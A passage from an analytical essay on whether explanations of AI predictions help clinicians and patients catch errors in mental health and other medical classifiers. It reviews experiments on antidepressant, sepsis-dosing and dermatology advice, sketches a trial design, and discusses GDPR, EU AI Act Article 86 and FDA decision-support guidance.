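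Azevedo proposes a new version in which one language model classifies the text and another explains the label. The second model is instructed to explain either the presence or the absence of suicidal thoughts, so it would presumably justify a wrong label too. A psychologist, a linguist and a computer scientist rated the explanations that three models wrote for ten texts. The psychologist's average ratings ranged from 4.5 to 4.9 out of 5. Azevedo expects such explanations to discourage blind acceptance of the labels, but ratings of clarity and clinical relevance can't show whether they do. A test would require professionals to read convincing explanations of wrong labels and decide whether to accept those labels.

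### Wrong advice about antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, measured decisions by asking 220 American clinicians, 195 of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five experts in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a best choice (1), a fair choice (0.5) or a worst choice (0). A clinician's accuracy was the average rating of the drugs they chose.

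Each clinician made 5 choices without advice and 12 with a recommendation presented as coming from a machine-learning model. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves, and each clinician saw 8 that were right and 4 that were wrong. One wrong recommendation was venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, for whom guidelines prefer other drugs.

Some recommendations had no explanation. Others had a placebo explanation, containing only the statement that the model used the patient's diagnosis codes. A feature-based explanation listed four details of the patient's history that had supposedly contributed to the recommendation. A rule-based explanation gave relevant prescribing advice, such as favouring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia. The clinicians' average accuracy was 0.357 without a recommendation, and the table gives their accuracy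 with one.

| Explanation | Right recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Feature-based | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rule-based | 0.390 | 0.327 |
| All types together | 0.384 | 0.299 |

Wrong recommendations lowered accuracy from 0.357 to 0.299. Accuracy was lowest, at 0.262, when a wrong recommendation came with a feature-based explanation. This was the only explanation type for which accuracy with wrong advice differed significantly from unaided accuracy.

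Jacobs and colleagues found that clinicians given wrong advice were less accurate with the feature-based explanation (0.262) than with no explanation (0.298), but the difference was not significant, so it does not show that the explanation added to the harm. Judging by the published confidence intervals, the gap of 0.036 is only about as large as its own standard error. The experiment still gives good reason to doubt that listing features protects clinicians from bad advice, since accuracy was no higher with the list than without it. Clinicians given wrong advice did best with the rule-based explanation, perhaps because they can check a prescribing rule against the patient's history, but this difference could also be due to chance.

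The clinicians lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice. Accepting every recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with recommendations, almost exactly their unaided score. They also had little sense of when they were wrong, as their confidence was 3.67 out of 5 without advice, 3.65 with right advice and 3.62 with wrong advice.

Two features of the study make its results harder to apply to a clinic. Jacobs and colleagues told participants that every recommendation came from a different model, so nobody could learn when to distrust a particular one. They also recruited online and paid each participant with a $20 gift card, so some may have answered carelessly, which would have hidden real differences between the explanations. Participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of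 the time, close to the roughly 4% expected from picking at random among 24 drugs, while those with no familiarity chose it 34% of the time.

McCradden (2021), in a published comment on the study titled *When is accuracy off-target?*, takes the results as a warning that explanations may introduce new risks for patients. She suggests that a list of patient details could be persuasive because it resembles a clinician's own reasoning. The simulated model estimated only how likely patients were to continue or stop a treatment, but a clinician who sees the patient's history beside the recommendation may assume that the model accounts for everything the clinician would consider. McCradden recommends stating clearly which single consideration the model covers, so that clinicians treat its output as one part of the decision.

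McCradden also questions whether accuracy is the right target for this task. Patients differ in which side effects they can tolerate and which drugs they can afford, so a clinician who chooses a different drug from the one the experts prefer may be serving her patient well. McCradden thinks accuracy suits diagnosis better, because a patient's preferences don't determine whether she has a disease. Detecting a suicidal crisis is closer to diagnosis, so errors are easier to define, although the decision to call the patient still involves her wishes.

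### Drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) separated the effect of an explanation from the effect of the advice it accompanied. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each reviewed 16 cases and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. Depending on the case, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a dose suggested by an AI system for treating sepsis, or the same suggestion with the factors that had most influenced it.

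The AI suggestion alone moved fluid doses by an average of 90 ml an hour from those prescribed without advice, and the suggestion with an explanation moved them by 85 ml an hour. Both versions moved the dose of the blood pressure drug by the same amount. The advice therefore clearly influenced prescribing, but adding an explanation did not increase that influence.

The doctors may not have used the explanations much. They took 79 seconds per case with the suggestion alone and 83 seconds with the explanation, which was not a significant difference. Some said the displayed factors were physiologically implausible, which may have made the explanations less persuasive.

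Nagendran and colleagues also asked the doctors how useful the explanations were. The ratings were unrelated to how closely a doctor's doses followed the suggestions that came with explanations. Clinicians' ratings of explanations, including which formats they prefer, may therefore not predict how an explanation will affect their decisions.

The experiment could not measure whether doctors relied on the AI appropriately, because experts do not agree on the right doses for sepsis. A doctor who moved towards the AI's dose may have been making an error or correcting one. Nagendran and colleagues cite evidence about errors from a study of 50 general practitioners, only 10% of whom correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

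### Skin disease, with lay people and doctors

The largest recent experiments varied both the explanation and whether the model's prediction was correct. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma, a skin cancer, from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 images with and without help from a model that classified 10 of them correctly. Everyone saw the model's prediction and confidence. Depending on the group, they also saw a heatmap of the image, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote these explanations to fit the separate classifier's predictions.

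The table shows how many percentage points the participants' accuracy changed when they had the model's help.

| Explanation | Model right | Model wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Overall accuracy was highest with written explanations, but they increased agreement with the model whether it was right or wrong, much like the explanation in the second column of the worked example. Because there were only two possible answers, any drop in accuracy in the "model wrong" column means more agreement with wrong predictions. This drop was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone.

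The overall gain depended on how often the model was right. Compared with the prediction alone, adding the written explanation raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the model was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the model was wrong. At those rates, the explanation would lower overall accuracy if the model were right less than about 58% of the time. Most flags from a crisis classifier with a low threshold are wrong, so an explanation with the same effects would do more harm than good on those flags, unless missing a crisis were considered much worse than raising a false alarm. The effects may differ for clinicians reading messages.

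The written explanations rarely described features that were absent from the image. In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V wrote that the mole's two halves did not match. A reader who checked the image would have found some support for this and might have become more confident in the wrong answer. The same could happen with text if an explanation quoted "I feel hopeless" from someone writing about learning to cook. The person did write those words, but they are poor evidence of depression.

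Xu and colleagues then tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Without help, the doctors' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. The model's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions hardly lowered the doctors' accuracy, whatever the explanation, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the doctors' expertise.

That conclusion is doubtful because the doctors' accuracy was already so low that it could not fall much further. If a doctor wrongly diagnosed eczema and then switched to the model's equally wrong diagnosis of Lyme disease, her accuracy would not change, even though she had accepted the model's error. To detect this, the researchers would have to count how often doctors adopted the model's wrong diagnosis.

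Xu and colleagues' comparison with 320 medical students has a related weakness. They call participants "deferential" if they were never right when the model was wrong, and found more such participants among the students than among the doctors. But someone who ignored the model and was right 11.5% of the time would be wrong about both of any two images 78% of the time, and could easily count as deferential. Less skilled participants are therefore more likely to get this label even if they rely on the model no more than others do. This may also partly explain why deferential participants had lower accuracy before they saw the model's advice.

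The doctors' accuracy improved by 8.1 points less with written explanations than with the prediction alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a news report on the study's August 2026 publication in *Nature Medicine*, says that clinicians performed best with only the prediction. That was true on average, but it is weak evidence that explanations made doctors less accurate.

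Written explanations did make the doctors' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI help, and the advantage persisted when the model was wrong. Doctors who are less confident when they are wrong can ask a colleague or order a test. An explanation could therefore make care safer without improving the first decision, if there is time to reconsider it.

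### Why the results conflict

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. In the Boamente experiment, explanations made professionals more critical. In intensive care, they didn't change how far doctors followed the advice, and among lay people judging moles, they increased agreement. The first result concerns trust, the second concerns influence, and only the third distinguishes right from wrong predictions.

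Reviews of the wider literature are also mixed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Explanations that score parts of the image, the counterpart of a text heatmap, often improved clinicians' opinions of the model, but their effect on decisions was less clear. Explanations that used similar cases or medical concepts were more often associated with better decisions as well. Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence methodologically fragile. Kelly and colleagues describe another review, by Rosenbacke and others, in which clear and relevant explanations sometimes increased clinicians' trust, while confusing ones had no effect or reduced it. These findings don't show that clear explanations help clinicians catch errors, since a clear explanation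 of a wrong output may also increase trust.

Explanations probably help most in tasks where they can make a slow check quick. For example, an explanation could lead a psychiatrist to the relevant minute of an hour-long interview, and she could then judge the passage herself instead of judging the model. An explanation should help less when a clinician is checking the label on a short message, which takes seconds anyway, or when an intensive-care doctor is checking a dose, because no quick check will show whether it was right.

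Explanations also expose some errors better than others. A faithful heatmap makes it easy to spot a model's reliance on a shortcut such as the phrase "me again", but a reader can easily miss a misread negation, and highlighting cannot show that the software cut off a paragraph.

Most of the explanations in these experiments could not have revealed how a model went wrong. Jacobs and colleagues had no model, so their explanations could not be faithful to one. GPT-4V explained a classifier's predictions without access to the classifier's workings. These studies are good evidence about how persuasive plausible reasons are, but they do not show whether a faithful explanation would help a clinician recognise a model's shortcut.

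Expertise may help because an expert can form her own opinion and compare the model's reasons with it. Clinicians worry about colleagues who cannot do this. In *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of clinicians' views, one describes novices who might "automatically follow" recommendations without considering whether they suit the patient. Experiments only partly support the idea that expertise helps. Nagendran and colleagues found no clear link between years of experience and following the AI's doses, and the difference between doctors and students in Xu and colleagues' study is hard to interpret. Kelly and colleagues summarise a study by Wysocki and others, which suggests that explanations can support less experienced staff but may also encourage over-reliance, so the staff who most need help may be the least able to judge it.

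An explanation can't help a clinician who doesn't read it, and a crisis team with a queue of flags may read very little. It also matters whether clinicians see the model's answer before forming their own. Xu and colleagues had half the participants answer before seeing the model's answer, while the others saw it first. Seeing it first increased the share of deferential doctors, and the increase was largest with written explanations, at 19 points. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups after everyone had made two decisions. Xu and colleagues recommend asking clinicians to commit to an opinion first, which seems sensible for reviewing interviews but would slow down a team that relies on flags to decide which messages to read.

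### A trial for mental health text

To settle the question for mental health text, researchers would need a working classifier, its real errors and a reliable answer for each text. Clinicians who had not seen the model's output could provide the answers by conducting structured interviews soon after the patients wrote the texts. Labels based on keywords or on the model's own training data would be unsuitable, because the trial might then count participants' correct judgments as wrong.

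The researchers would randomly divide the kind of clinicians who review flags into four groups and give them all the same texts:

- One group would see only the text.
- Another would also see the model's label and probability.
- A third would see the label, the probability and an explanation that had passed deletion tests on that model.
- The last would see the label, the probability and an explanation in the same format, made of passages that experts find convincing but chosen without using the model.

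The main outcomes would be the shares of correct and wrong labels that clinicians accept. The tested explanation would be worth adding if clinicians who saw it rejected more wrong labels than those who saw only the label and probability, without rejecting more correct ones. If the merely convincing passages worked just as well, the benefit would not come from faithfulness. Comparison with the group given only the text would show whether the model helped at all.

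The trial would need to show each clinician far more errors than earlier experiments did. Jacobs and colleagues showed each clinician one wrong recommendation with each type of explanation, and Xu and colleagues showed each lay person two wrong predictions in total. If clinicians accept half of all wrong labels without an explanation, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 40% would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong labels in each group. But judgements by the same clinician tend to be correlated. With 20 wrong labels per clinician and a modest correlation of 0.1, the trial would need about 1,115 judgements in each group, or 56 clinicians.

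Those 20 errors should include shortcuts, misread negations and texts that the software cut short, so that the researchers can see which kinds an explanation helps clinicians catch. They should also include cases where the model missed a patient, which means showing clinicians some unflagged messages. The results would indicate whether negative predictions are worth explaining.

Participants should have about as much time per text as they have at work, and in each group that sees the model's output, half should record their own opinion before seeing it. Researchers should also run the trial over several sessions with the same model and tell clinicians afterwards which labels were wrong. Explanations may be most useful once a clinician has learned that flags based on a certain phrase tend to be false alarms, and no participant could learn that in a single sitting with a dozen cases.

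If the explanations helped, a second stage could test them in a clinic. Researchers could randomly assign the weeks in which the team sees explanations with its flags. They could not ethically plant wrong labels among real patients, so they would interview a random sample of flagged and unflagged patients to find out who had been in crisis. Suicides are too rare to serve as the outcome in a trial of this size, so the researchers could count how many patients in crisis got a call within a day, and how many calls went to patients who did not need one.

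## What patients are told, and what the law requires

A patient knows things that the text doesn't show, such as whether she was joking or whether the words were hers. She can use that knowledge only if someone tells her that the classifier flagged the text and shows her the passage that led to the flag. European law entitles her to an explanation of some automated decisions, while the main US guidance concerns what software shows to clinicians.

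### Evidence from patients and lay people

Few studies seem to have shown patients an explanation of an automated assessment of their own mental health. The closest evidence comes from surveys about AI in general and from experiments in which lay people judged other medical predictions. None of these studies measured whether an explanation of a flag upsets people, makes them less willing to confide in a clinician, or leads them to correct an error.

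*Patient Perspectives on AI for Mental Health Care* reports a survey of 500 people, who overwhelmingly held the mental health professional responsible for errors involving AI. They also said they would trust a professional less if the professional's assessment disagreed with the AI's, although 137 (27%) did not know how they would react. A clinician who overrules a false flag could therefore lose some of the patient's trust, so the patient may need an explanation of the clinician's decision as well as of the model's output. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* also reports a survey of 500 adults, in which several vulnerable groups saw potential harms in such uses of AI. Both surveys measured expectations, which may differ from how people would react to a real flag.

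*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) asked 94 people recruited online and 69 medical students to rate how well they understood different kinds of explanations of medical predictions. The table gives their average ratings for each kind.

| Explanation | Online participants | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP scores in a chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Leave-one-out scores in a chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
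| Leave-one-out scores in words | 6.55 | 6.73 |

The online participants found the two charts about equally hard to understand, so having the result in words is what helped them. The students rated leave-one-out higher in both formats. Patients are probably more like the online participants, 85% of whom were unfamiliar with medical algorithms. But the ratings measure how well people felt they understood, and people can misread an explanation and still feel sure of it.

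In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026), an online study of a skin cancer classifier, lay participants first learned a standard rule for recognising suspicious moles, so that they had some basis for judging the predictions. A patient checking a flag on her own message already has such a basis, because she knows what she meant.

Patients might still accept a convincing explanation that is unfaithful to the model. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) has a design that could test this. Lay people and experts saw four kinds of explanation of image classifiers, each either faithful or unfaithful to the model and either consistent or inconsistent with what people already know. They then recommended or rejected each model. A version for patients could use messages the patients had written themselves and count how many errors they corrected.

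### What a patient can correct

Some errors are easy to fix once the patient sees the passage. "I wanted to die" may have continued "of embarrassment". A clinician can catch this too if the screen shows the whole sentence, but other errors look the same to her as they do to the model:

- **Sarcasm.** "Living the dream" can be a complaint, and only someone who knows the writer may be able to tell.
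- **Dialect.** In parts of northern England, "starved" can mean very cold. A model or a clinician from elsewhere might take it as a remark about eating, which is one of the PHQ-9's topics.
- **A wrongly ascribed symptom.** "I can't sleep" may describe life with a newborn baby.
- **Someone else's words.** A message may contain song lyrics or a friend's text, and a clinical note may contain a relative's account. In the psychosis-risk system described earlier, the scored sentences were a language model's wording, not the patient's.

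A clinician could learn all this by asking, but she needs a reason to ask. She also can't simply accept every correction, because some people at risk hide that risk. She has to weigh each correction with the other evidence about the patient.

Patients also need a faithful explanation to correct the software's mistakes. Suppose an unfaithful heatmap of the "me again" message highlights "hopeless" and "can't sleep", and the patient explains that "hopeless" referred to her cooking and that a baby keeps her awake. Her corrections would be accurate, but they wouldn't address the cause of the flag, because the software would flag the message even without those words.

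### Risks of showing people the words

Showing a patient the words that led a classifier to flag her as ill could harm her, although the studies above did not test this. She may feel that the clinic has been watching her, or mistake a score for a diagnosis. A patient in crisis may be distressed to see her own despair quoted back to her. She may also learn which words prompt a call from the clinic and stop using them, which would leave her clinician less informed and make the next crisis harder to detect.

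The passage may also contain information that someone else gave in confidence. If a daughter told the clinic that her father talks about dying, showing him the passage could harm both of them.

These risks are mostly a reason to be careful about timing. A clinic could first make sure the patient is safe, then have a clinician go through the passage with her and let her decide how much detail she wants. An automatic message with highlighted words would not offer that support.

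### One case from flag to correction

Suppose a publicly run online therapy programme asks applicants to describe their situation. One woman writes, "My brother texted me 'I can't go on'. I'm all right, but I don't know how to help him." A classifier estimates a 0.35 probability that she has suicidal thoughts. The software rejects every applicant who scores above 0.05, enters "suicidal thoughts" in her record and sends her a standard letter. The table shows what she would need at each step to put this right.

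| Step | What she needs to know |
|---|---|
| She receives the letter | That software scored her message, that nobody read it, and that the score led to both the refusal and the entry in her record |
| She checks the input | The full text the software processed, including where it cut anything off |
| She looks for the error | That the software ascribed suicidal thoughts to her because of "I can't go on" |
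| She finds out whether it mattered | That without her brother's words the probability would have been 0.02, below the limit |
| She asks for a correction | Who can change the decision, how to reach them, and where to get help in the meantime |
| The programme replies | Whether a person reconsidered her application, what her record now contains, and who received the old entry |

A heatmap would help only with part of the third step. It would highlight "I can't go on", but it would not show that the programme had recorded the thought as hers. Her message was accurate, so the programme has to correct the conclusion it drew, not the input.

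If the software deletes each text after analysing it, as the Brazilian system described earlier does, she could not complete the second step. Whoever reads her reply should also ask about her brother, because someone may have been in danger even though the flag was wrong about her.

### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

*AI Applications Integrating Legal and Regulatory Perspectives in Mental Health* (Kandeel, Abo Hamza and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 studies and found that only six addressed legal or regulatory compliance.

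In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see the personal data an organisation holds about them and to have errors corrected. These rights apply even if a person made the decision. They would let the applicant obtain her message and probably her score. It is less clear whether "suicidal thoughts" counts as an error of fact or as an opinion she can only dispute.

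The right to an explanation is narrower. Article 22 restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. If such a decision uses health data, it is allowed only with the person's explicit consent or for substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards are required in both cases. When an organisation makes a decision covered by Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences.

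The refusal in the example probably falls under Article 22, because nobody read the message, but a flag that a nurse reads before deciding to call probably does not. The case of a nurse who calls everyone on the list without reading is harder to classify. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, describes a 2023 ruling by the EU's highest court that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding on a contract. The same reasoning could apply to a clinic that always acts on a score, but that is an inference from a case about credit.

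In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what "meaningful information" requires. The case began when an Austrian phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company told her only that it had weighted certain details about her equally. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An expert appointed by the Austrian court thought she should receive the formula, the value assigned to each of her details, and a list of scores from the surrounding year for comparison.

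The Court of Justice did not adopt that list. It ruled that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet this standard. Even if the calculation is complicated, the explanation must let her understand which of her data the company used and how. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she may see.

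Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025) summarises the judgment as requiring detailed information on "the data and formulas", but the Court held only that a complex formula is not enough.

A heatmap alone would probably not satisfy the ruling, though the Court did not discuss heatmaps. If it were unfaithful to the model, it would not describe the procedure "actually applied". Even a faithful heatmap would show only which words influenced the score, not the limit of 0.05 or the rule that a score above it led to refusal.

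A statement of what would have changed the result comes closer. The Court said the Austrian judges could accept an explanation of how far different data would have led to a different outcome. The applicant might be told, "Without the sentence you quoted from your brother, we would not have refused you." But the Court was discussing credit profiles, which contain a limited number of details. A message can be changed in countless ways, so the programme would have to choose a change that would both alter the result and make sense to her.

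The GDPR also lets national laws restrict these rights to protect the person concerned or other people. Such a law might allow a clinic to withhold the daughter's confidential remark, but the restriction would have to be necessary and proportionate.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions people make with the help of software. Under *Article 86* (European Commission website), a person affected by such a decision can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law does not already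 provide it.

The system must be on a list in the Act's Annex III. The version adopted by the European Union (2024) includes systems that assess eligibility for public services such as healthcare, and systems for emergency patient triage. The therapy programme's classifier probably belongs to the first group. According to an example from the European Commission, that group excludes a tool that only identifies people who may need preventive care, provided nobody uses its output to set priorities.

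The law is less clear about crisis classifiers. *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, a commentary on draft guidelines by the law firm Osborne Clarke, suggests that a chatbot could count as emergency triage if it assesses urgency in mental health crises and directs the response. Article 86 does not cover a depression classifier that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since it comes under a different annex.

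Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by product laws, such as medical devices. The regulation did not amend Article 86, which sets out the right to an explanation. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, another law firm's commentary, the dates of all other obligations are unchanged. If that is correct, that right has applied since August 2026.

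Two provisions may nevertheless leave the right in Article 86 with little effect for now. The rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed, so a clinic could argue that it has no high-risk system until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. The wording of Article 86 does not settle how these provisions affect it.

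A heatmap alone would not satisfy Article 86, because it does not explain what part the score played in the refusal. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should include the system's purpose and the specific data it used, so that people can recognise and challenge a violation of their rights. These details would help the applicant, but Article 86 does not list them.

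### FDA guidance on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses explanations mainly when deciding which software to regulate. Its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026), interprets a law that exempts some software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The exemption gives patients no right to an explanation and does not cover software that makes recommendations to patients.

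To qualify, software must meet four criteria, one of which is that it must let clinicians independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. A developer who can't meet this criterion may still sell the product, but as a device under FDA oversight.

In the version dated 29 January, the FDA (2026) states that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not meet this criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review. A system that alerts a response team to possible suicidal crises would therefore probably be a device, however good its explanations. The guidance does not mention suicide risk, but its examples of devices include software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis.

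For less urgent uses, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the software's purpose, its inputs, how the developers built and tested it, and which patients the data came from. It also recommends that the output show the clinician any missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. Developers may choose another approach that enables independent review.

According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the disclosure requirements in the 2022 version seemed "virtually impossible to meet". The current version advises developers to put the information most relevant to the decision first and offer further detail as appropriate.

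A heatmap would provide only a small part of this information. One of the FDA's examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails the criterion partly because clinicians cannot see which key variables influenced the suggestions. A faithful heatmap could help with that. But the software also fails because its developer does not adequately disclose the inputs or give details of the training and test data, and a heatmap would not supply that information.

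Another example is software that ranks depression treatments using a database of clinical studies. It clearly identifies the information it takes from the patient's record, but it still fails because clinicians cannot read the full studies or see which ones best match the patient, and because it does not show considerations such as each treatment's label warnings. Highlighting words in the patient's notes would not supply any of this information.
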